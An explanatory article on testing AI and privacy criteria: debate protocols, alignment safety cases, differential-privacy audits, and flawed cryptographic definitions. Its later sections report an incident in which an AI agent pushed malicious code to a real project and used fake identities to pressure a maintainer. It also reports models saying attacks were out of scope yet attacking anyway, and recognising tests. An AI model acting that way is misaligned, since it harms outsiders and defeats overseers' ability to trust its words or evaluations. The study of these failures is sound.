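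The methods also fail in deep networks, even untrained ones. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited anyone to improve them on random networks with eight hidden layers and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

On December 4, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its cumulative squared error finite, which would make it faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Sampling can't do this, because its squared error after *N* samples is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching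 sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling.

This is a clear advantage over the original problem, where no calculation could settle whether a reporter was honest. ARC can now compare estimates with known averages, pose problems to outside mathematicians and have an AI disprove a conjecture.

But the new problem leaves out much of the old one. Suppose the catastrophe detector judges the vault by its video. A perfect estimator could then establish that the video will almost never show an empty vault, but the thief with the photograph would still go unnoticed. ARC acknowledges that an AI smarter than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem. Winer's list of what the plan still needs includes "something to align to", which is an exact function that scores outcomes, and a way to handle real inputs, such as people's messages to a chatbot,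 which don't follow a simple formula. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which was meant to catch the photograph, is now listed as optional.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, keeps the human judge but has two AI systems compete. The systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The human then picks the system that gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy, as in an incentive-compatible auction.

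The proposal is based on an analogy with complexity theory. Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win within 40 moves in a game like chess. The judge can't search every possible game, and a single adviser can't prove the answer by showing one game, because Black might have played better. Instead, two debaters play the game, one as White and the other as Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when White can force a win.

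A judge who can check a short proof from one adviser can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, each arguing for a different digit.

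In 2024, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. This measures how well debate works when the judge lacks information that the experimenters have, but it can't measure how well it works when no human knows the answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

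The theorem about PSPACE assumes both debaters play perfectly, which may take more computing power than any real machine has. A dishonest debater can take advantage of this limit. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described experiments at OpenAI in which people debated questions such as hard physics problems. Dishonest debaters could present long arguments in which each step seemed plausible. Their opponents knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

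Suppose the question is whether a program with 1,000 parts contains a hidden back door. The dishonest debater claims that each part is safe, so the whole program is too. The honest debater has good reason to think that one part is unsafe, but can't tell which. If the judge inspects one part at random, there is a 99.9% chance that it will be a safe one and the judge will miss the back door. The judge can't distrust all arguments like this, because an honest debater would defend a safe program in the same way.

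*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, solves part of the problem. It covers questions that could be answered by a long but manageable calculation, which may include many human judgments. One debater writes out the calculation, and the other can point to any step that looks wrong. The judge then checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the calculation takes, even if the opponent has exponentially more. But this works only if the honest debater can check each step, which nobody can do in the back door example.

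The same three researchers proposed a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025):

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

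The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can assign each of the 1,000 parts a 99.9% probability of being safe. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the prover hasn't established that the program is safe. To win, the prover would have to find a part whose probability is clearly wrong, and a dishonest prover may not be able to find one either.

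An honest prover with a perfectly safe program has the same difficulty. Each part is 100% safe, but the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to argue about, so the estimate for the whole program stays at 37%. The theorem therefore requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cause only a small change in the probability of the conclusion. An argument about the average of 1,000 measurements is stable, because raising each one by 0.1% raises the average by 0.1%. For stable arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

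Researchers can easily measure how much computation a debater uses, and they can test whether a particular argument is stable by changing its probabilities. But nobody can test whether every important true claim has a stable argument. For example, there may be no stable argument for the claim that a program contains no back door, and alignment researchers care a great deal about claims like that.

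### A safety case with four claims

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sketched how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims, and developers could measure only part of what each one needs:

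| Claim | What developers could measure | What they couldn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | How often it beats earlier versions of itself | Whether it avoids trying strategies that training would have rewarded |
| Doing well at debate means that the agent is mostly honest | How often judges are right when researchers already know the answer | How often they are right when nobody knows it |
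| The agent doesn't become much less honest in use | Its debate results on samples of new work | Its honesty in work that nobody samples |
| The company can tolerate some errors | How much damage typical errors do in trial projects | How much damage the agent could do with errors it chose carefully |

Theorems about debate help mainly with the second claim, and they assume that human judges are right about the simplest questions. If judges consistently make the same mistake, training will reward debaters for exploiting it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues present the sketch as a list of research problems, not a finished argument.

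The sketch also aims for less than the report on latent knowledge did. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that would never give a clearly wrong answer when the AI knew better. The safety case allows an agent that is mostly honest, and limits its use to work where a few lies would do little harm. This standard suits research that people can repeat and check, but it suits guarding the diamond much less, because a single lie would be enough to lose it. If the AI predicted the theft from facts that no human could follow, an honest debater might have no argument that the judge would understand.

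## Testing for violations when compliance cannot be confirmed

Nobody can confirm that an AI agent is as honest as a safety case requires, but someone might catch it lying. An audit is an organized search for violations, in which the auditor attacks a system and measures how often the attack succeeds. A successful attack shows that the system violates its criterion by at least a certain amount. If the attack fails, the system might meet the criterion, or the auditor might have chosen a weak attack.

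Audits give the clearest results when a criterion sets an exact limit on every attacker's success. Differential privacy, a criterion for programs that handle personal data, sets such a limit.

### What differential privacy requires

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly uses a random device that makes them answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is only three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so anyone who answers "yes" can plausibly deny cheating. The researchers can still estimate the share of people who have cheated, because it determines the expected share of "yes" answers. If 30% have cheated, about 40% will answer "yes".

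Differential privacy generalizes this idea. A randomized algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In the survey, δ is 0 and e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

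When the algorithm trains a neural network, its output is the network, so the criterion limits how well anyone can tell from the network whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was included can't extract it either. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the network in one step and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. A proof then gives an upper limit on ε.

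### Why running the algorithm cannot confirm it

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets and every set of outputs. Suppose a program adds the right noise but prints its whole database once in a billion runs. If δ is 0, the program violates the definition for every value of ε, but a tester would need about a billion runs to see the leak once.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that this difficulty is general. If a tester can efficiently verify an algorithm's privacy guarantee just by running the algorithm, then an attacker can break the guarantee by efficiently telling some pair of databases apart.

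Suppose one algorithm tosses a fair coin whatever the database contains. Another does the same, except that for one database the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. The second algorithm has an ε of about 0.002, so it violates a guarantee of 0.001, but a tester would need about a million tosses with that database to notice. A tester limited to 100 runs can only test a guarantee loose enough for violations to show up in that many runs. An algorithm that barely meets such a guarantee reveals almost as much to an attacker as one that violates it.

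Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the algorithm's owner must provide more access or information. Even full access is not enough in general, since *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) reports that checking privacy from the algorithm itself is complete for a class of problems at least as hard as NP. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends basing trust on a proof and using tests to look for mistakes in the proof or the code.

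### Turning an attack into a number

To audit a training algorithm, the auditor picks a dataset *D* and adds one record to make *D*′. The auditor trains many networks on each dataset, then uses an attack to guess which networks were trained on *D*′. The attack's true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of networks trained on *D*′ that it labels correctly, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of networks trained on *D* that it mislabels as trained on *D*′.

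Let *S* be the set of networks for which the attack guesses "member". The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack has a true-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and δ is too small to matter. The ratio is 30, so ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. This attack misses 70% of members, but it still refutes any claim that ε is below 3.4. The auditor doesn't have to show that the attack is the best possible one, because the definition limits every attack.

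An attack that guesses "member" equally often in both cases gives a lower bound on ε of ln 1 = 0, which the auditor already knew because ε is never negative.

The rates in the formula are true probabilities, but an auditor has only counts from a limited number of networks. If an attack finds one member and produces no false positives, the observed rates would seem to prove that ε is infinite, though a couple more trials might give a very different estimate. Auditors therefore calculate the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate, and put those in the formula instead.

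| Networks trained on each dataset | True positives | False positives | ε from the raw rates | Lower bound on ε with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

### An image that exposed a bug

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method on a new training scheme called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 10^(−5). An ε of 0.21 would mean that any attack's true-positive rate could be at most about 1.23 times its false-positive rate, plus δ.

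Tramèr and colleagues took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 networks on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus this one. They guessed that a network had been trained on the extra image if its loss on that image, a measure of its error, was below 2.64. They guessed this for 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

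The raw rates differ by a factor of 28. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues took the true-positive rate to be at least 4.491% and the false-positive rate to be at most 0.274%, which gives

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

This is 13 times the claimed value, and the chance of so strong a result if the bound were false is below one in ten billion. The researchers had chosen the image and the cutoff of 2.64 in preliminary runs, and they discarded those networks because reusing them would have made the luckiest of many attacks look stronger than it was.

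The audit revealed a violation but not its cause, which Tramèr and colleagues found by examining the code. The code limited each image's influence but added noise as if that limit were smaller by a factor of 4,096, the number of images in a batch. The researchers knew of two other projects with very similar mistakes. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory, although the added noise makes the network considerably less accurate.

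A much smaller audit of 1,000 networks, which take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence. But if the attack had failed, its failure would not have confirmed the claim, because another image might have worked.

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, as it was here, the proof or the code must be wrong. If a proof gives 8 and an audit gives 1, the true value could be anywhere between them, and a better attack or proof might narrow the gap.

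### Auditing with one training run

Few people can afford to train a large model even twice just to audit it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), by Thomas Steinke and colleagues, showed how to do it with a single run:

1. Prepare many unusual examples, called canaries.
2. Toss a fair coin for each canary, and add it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
3. Train the model once.
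4. Guess that the canaries on which the model has the lowest loss were in the data and that those with the highest loss were not. Skip the doubtful ones.
5. Count the correct guesses.

The coin makes the odds even for each canary, and if δ is 0, the trained model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. A guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If the auditor gets 180 of 200 guesses right, the 90% success rate corresponds to an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, and allowing for chance lowers the bound to about 1.7. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least about 3.5, so auditing very leaky algorithms takes more guesses.

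A one-run audit can also miss a leak. Suppose an algorithm publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew whether every canary but one was included could work out whether the remaining one was, so the algorithm has no finite ε. But an auditor who has to guess whether each canary was included will do no better than chance. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies how close one-run audits can get to the true ε, and notes earlier evidence that for some algorithms they fall short no matter how many canaries are used.

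*UniAud* (2025) points out that one-run audits based only on the finished model give much looser bounds than audits that can observe training, and may understate the real risk. Two methods from 2026 aim to get more information from a single run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but don't interfere with each other. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of canary scores, which is approximately a bell curve, instead of reducing each score to a yes-or-no guess.

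*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits already released models by comparing records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. The records were not assigned to these groups at random, so the groups may also differ in other ways. If the training data were news stories from 2024 and the comparison stories were from 2026, an attack could separate them by date even if the model leaked nothing. The method corrects for such differences, as an observational study in medicine does, and its bound is only as reliable as that correction.

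### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI misalignment has no counterpart to ε. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. This description is sensible but doesn't specify how often a model may fail or on which tasks, so an evaluator who observes a failure can't convert it into a bound on how misaligned the model is.

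Companies instead make broad arguments from many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. The evidence about hidden misalignment includes experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their reason will weaken as models improve.

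Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

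Their doubt about detection resembles the problem of a failed privacy attack, except that here nobody can say how strong the attack was. METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests, and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

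The same difficulty affects any test that finds no violations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. This is evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage in the situations they tested, but it doesn't put an upper limit on sabotage in other situations.

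### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

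Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5. If the runs had been independent, the usual calculation would put the underlying rate between about 10% and 36%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent and this interval isn't valid.

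AISI then investigated the attack with simulated tools, so that nobody else could be affected. When an agent works for a long time, software replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

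With about four additions telling it who would be hurt, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anyone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have concluded that it respected the limits of its task. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

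Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". However, Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the evidence doesn't establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or only excused it.

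### Models that recognize a test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
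| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The two zeros may have different causes. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

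But the newer Anthropic models also recognized much more often that someone might be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

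A model that is aware of being in a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have carried out some of its attacks thinking it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real, and some models suspect a simulation even in ordinary use.

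Privacy auditors rarely have this problem. An ordinary training algorithm handles a canary like any other record, so the auditor's measurements also apply when nobody is auditing.

### What an agreed definition would add

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

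An agreed definition would help with the first problem. Suppose a company claimed that on any permitted task, its model would attack an outsider in fewer than 1% of runs. If the simulated challenges counted as permitted tasks, a rate of 60% would refute the claim, just as Tramèr and colleagues refuted a claimed ε of 0.21. The definition would also have to specify in advance whether an attack counts if the model says its target is simulated, which people now argue about after seeing the results.

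Even a rough threshold can make a disagreement more precise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

There is also a good case that a definition would add little. People could see without one that creating fake identities to trick a programmer was wrong. METR's main doubt was about failures that the tests might have missed, and defining misalignment more exactly would not make the tests better at finding them. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence about what models do and how well companies' precautions work. She also notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on existing alignment benchmarks, and an agreed definition could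 become another target for training.

Differential privacy also has an advantage that a definition of misalignment might lack. One attack on one image gives a lower bound on ε, and ε limits the success of every other attack. Nobody knows of a similar quantity that connects different kinds of misbehavior. How often a model attacks software maintainers doesn't determine how often it would sabotage research, even if a definition counted both as misalignment.

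Even without such a definition, evaluators could use the idea of canaries to measure part of what worries METR. Developers could train models to have known faults, such as a tendency to falsify certain results, and count how many an independent team finds. If the team found nine out of ten, its failure to find similar faults in a new model would be evidence that the model doesn't have them. It would be much weaker evidence about faults that nobody had thought to plant, or about a model that was better at recognizing the test.

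## Judging whether a criterion clarifies or only looks rigorous

AI companies and evaluators might one day agree on a definition of misalignment, but people can agree on a bad definition. In 2014, a dozen entries in a cryptography competition claimed to meet a definition that turned out to describe the wrong goal. Anyone who proposes or relies on a formal criterion can look for such problems by asking six questions:

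1. Does the criterion rule anything out?
2. Could someone write a program that applies it, given unlimited computing power?
3. Does it still contain the hard part of the problem?
4. Would a system that met it do what people wanted?
5. Has it led anyone to an attack, an impossibility proof or a better design?
6. Have people who defined the same idea separately reached the same result?

Nobody has to check whether a particular system meets the criterion to answer these, so they also work for uncheckable criteria.

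### Symbols that hide the hard part

A good way to answer the first question is to look for the worst system that meets the criterion. Every policy meets Pareto optimality, for example, so an agent that always does nothing would qualify.

The second question reveals symbols whose values nobody knows how to calculate. Suppose someone defines a perfect chess program as one that always plays the move *m* with the highest ideal goodness, *G*(*m*). A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers as placeholders for *G*, but wouldn't know how to write the function that calculates *G*. Shannon's search instead defines a move's value in terms of the games that could follow it.

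An outline of the program is enough, because nobody has to run it. For example, the criterion for pseudorandom generators passes once we limit the attacker's size and running time. The program would list every distinguisher within those limits, play both games with each one for every possible combination of random choices, and report the largest advantage. Every step is clear, even though the program would take far too long to run.

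Sometimes a writer notices a gap and covers it with a new symbol. AIXI's definition ignores the possibility that an action might damage the agent's own computer. Someone could try to fix this by adding a residual term:

value of action *a* = expected reward + *R*(*a*)

*R*(*a*) stands for the value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware and thinking. The formula now has a term for the problem, but nobody knows how to calculate *R*. A program with unlimited computing power could approximate the original AIXI, but nobody could write a program for the new version.

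A criterion that contains an undefined term may still be worth working on if its authors point out the gap. For example, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it has no definition of "mechanistic", so readers know which part of the matching sampling principle is unfinished.

### Problems that become too easy

A criterion can be completely precise and still not address the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose researchers ask how an AI could safely design its own successor. One proposal is that the AI should simulate the successor exactly and approve it if the results are good. This is easy to program with unlimited computing power. But an AI must be larger than any AI it simulates exactly, so it could never approve a successor as large as itself. The proposal doesn't explain how to trust a system without predicting everything it will do, which was the hard part of the problem.

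People who use unbounded analysis are wary of a paper that was very easy to write and doesn't make the problem any clearer. Ease of writing was never strong evidence, since some good definitions are short. It is even weaker evidence now that AI can quickly produce pages of difficult mathematics, because a paper can look difficult even if nobody has worked on the hard part of the problem.

It is more useful to identify what the proposal simplified away and turn that into a new requirement. In this case, the AI must be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance each action the successor will take. Researchers then studied agents that search for proofs about their successors. This model was just as unrealistic, but it raised a problem they didn't know how to solve, which suggested that they had kept at least some of the difficulty.

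### The cipher definition that promised too much

OAE1, a definition of online authenticated encryption, failed the fourth question. In this kind of encryption, the sender encrypts a message piece by piece as it arrives.

In ordinary authenticated encryption, a sender who uses the same nonce twice with the same key may lose all security. Senders reuse nonces surprisingly often, usually by mistake. Rogaway gives the example of KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi encryption. In 2006 he and Thomas Shrimpton defined a safer kind of encryption, in which a repeated nonce reveals only whether the sender has repeated an entire message. But every bit of the ciphertext must depend on every bit of the message, so the sender can't transmit anything until the whole message is available. This makes it unsuitable for live video, or for a chip that can't store a long message.

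In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed the definition OAE1 as a compromise. Under this definition, a scheme divides a message into blocks of, for example, 16 bytes, and encrypts each block using only that block and the ones before it. A tag at the end lets the receiver detect forgeries. If a nonce repeats, messages that start with the same blocks get ciphertexts that match in those blocks, but nothing else is supposed to leak. The definition quickly became popular, and Rogaway counts a dozen claims to meet it among the 2014 submissions to CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption.

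*Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance* (Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues, 2018), which Rogaway co-wrote and which first appeared in 2015, shows that this small leak can reveal a whole secret. Suppose a browser uses the same nonce for every message it encrypts, and each message begins with text chosen by an attacker and ends with a secret 16-byte cookie that identifies a logged-in user.

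1. The attacker gets the browser to encrypt 15 A's followed by the cookie. The first block contains the A's and the cookie's first byte.
2. The attacker inserts a guessed byte between the A's and the cookie, and tries all 256 possible values. Only the correct guess produces the same first block of ciphertext as before.
3. The attacker then uses 14 A's and the byte already found to discover the second byte, and continues in this way.

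Each byte takes about 256 requests, so the whole 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096, whereas guessing all the bytes at once could take 2^128 attempts. The attack works against every scheme that meets OAE1, whatever its block size. The BEAST attack had already used the same idea against the encryption of web traffic in 2011.

The published definition also mistakenly left out the tag, so a ciphertext would have been exactly as long as the message, with no room for anything that could detect forgeries. Later papers mostly copied the mistake, and Hoang and colleagues had to ask one of the original authors what the definition was supposed to be.

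Claims about OAE1 grew stronger over time. The 2012 paper called it "slightly weaker" than the 2006 definition, but later talks described schemes that met it as "nonce-free". Other designers claimed resistance to repeated nonces based on even weaker definitions. Under the weakest definition that Hoang and colleagues list, a sender who repeats a nonce with the same header loses all security.

### How OAE2 repaired the definition

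Rogaway doesn't consider the attack OAE1's worst fault, since any online scheme may be open to it. He thinks the worse fault is that OAE1 measures how closely a scheme resembles a poorly chosen ideal. Hoang and colleagues replaced OAE1 with OAE2. The table shows what the change means for a company that streams films, something Netflix already had its own protocol for.

| OAE1 | Problem for streaming | OAE2 |
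|---|---|---|
| The cipher's designer fixes the block size | It has nothing to do with how much a player can store or how long viewers will wait | The user divides the message into segments of any length |
| A single tag comes at the end | The player can't trust any of the film until it has all of it | Each segment has its own protection, so the player can check it immediately |
| The definition covers only whole blocks | It doesn't specify what security means for other lengths | The definition covers every length |

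In OAE2's ideal, the third segment *M*₃ becomes *C*₃ = *f*(*M*₃), where *f* is a random function that never gives two different segments the same ciphertext. Each combination of the nonce and the earlier segments, *M*₁ and *M*₂, has its own *f*, so if someone changes, removes or reorders a segment, the receiver's checks fail from that point on. The last segment uses a different function, so an attacker can't cut off the end of a film and pass off the rest as complete.

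This protection typically adds 16 bytes to each segment. That is less than 2% of a one-kilobyte segment, but it turns a single byte into 17. The user can now decide whether the shorter wait is worth the extra data.

Repeating a nonce is still unsafe under OAE2, and the attack on the cookie still works. Hoang and colleagues conclude that no online scheme can offer the protection people had expected from OAE1, so part of the repair was to stop promising it. They advise users not to repeat nonces.

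Hoang and colleagues also answer two objections from OAE1's defenders. The first is that comparing OAE1 with OAE2 is unfair because they solve different problems. Hoang and colleagues agree that the problems differ, but argue that OAE1 solves one that practitioners don't have. The second is that OAE1 was only meant as a second line of defense, which is better than nothing. They accept that a weak definition can be useful if people are clear about how weak it is, but a term like "nonce-free" suggests the opposite.

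A better definition didn't prevent mistakes in the mathematics. Hoang and colleagues offered two constructions, CHAIN and STREAM. The first published version of CHAIN had bugs despite its proof, and they later corrected it. At least one developer wanted to use both constructions, according to the 2017 mailing-list thread *Severe flaw in all generality*.

### Goals that nobody needs

A definition can also describe a goal perfectly even if the goal has little value. In entity authentication, Alice and Bob exchange messages until each is sure they have just spoken to the other. Rogaway and Bellare worked on this because it was a popular problem, but Rogaway came to see it as nearly pointless. Bob may already have left, and Alice has learned nothing that would help her continue the conversation securely. Rogaway admits that he may be overstating this, since entity authentication may be exactly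 what some smart cards need. He is more troubled that pointless goals don't bother other researchers much.

To avoid this, a writer can name someone who would use a system that met the criterion and say what they would do with it.

### Results and agreement

A criterion that leads to results people wouldn't otherwise have found shows a good sign that it clarifies. The definition of authenticated encryption did this when it helped Rogaway break dual counter mode. New designs are weaker evidence if the only argument for them is that they meet the criterion. OAE1 inspired many designs, but the most useful result came from people who doubted the criterion.

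Agreement between separate definitions is also limited evidence. In 2003, Pierre-Alain Fouque and colleagues defined security against attackers who see a message's blocks one at a time. *Linking Online Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption and Blockwise Attack Models* (Endignoux and Vizár, 2017) shows that these definitions are almost equivalent to OAE1, and fully equivalent once one missing property is added. So OAE1 did not merely reflect one team's wording, but two teams can capture the same idea when users need a different one. Similarly, the binarized scoring rule met the standard definition of truthfulness and still produced false reports.

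### Mathematics as decoration

*Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) criticizes economics papers that mix words and symbols without linking them tightly. When Robert Solow wrote about capital in the 1950s, the word matched a variable in his equations, figures in the national accounts, and machines that anyone could see. Romer contrasts this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, in which production depends on "location", which has no unit and which nobody can observe. The paper still assumes that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more 5-year-old.

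Another of his examples involves a limit. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll called two kinds of economy "observationally equivalent". The first grows at a steady rate. The second eventually grows at the same rate, but only once rare new knowledge arrives. If that takes a billion years on average, anyone who measured growth in the next few centuries would almost certainly see the difference. The two economies match in the limit, but people can only measure growth on particular dates. People can make the same mistake with criteria about long-run behavior, such as logical induction and asymptotic security.

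Romer worried that readers who can't tell real mathematical theory from decoration will eventually distrust both, and that writers will then have little reason to do the hard work of making their mathematics meaningful.

But the accusation of mathiness is easy to make. Romer also criticized a calculation by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, following an earlier critique by Per Krusell and Tony Smith. Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that Krusell and Smith were the ones guilty of mathiness. A critic can make such a dispute easier to settle by identifying a specific meaningless symbol or a theorem that doesn't support the paper's claim.

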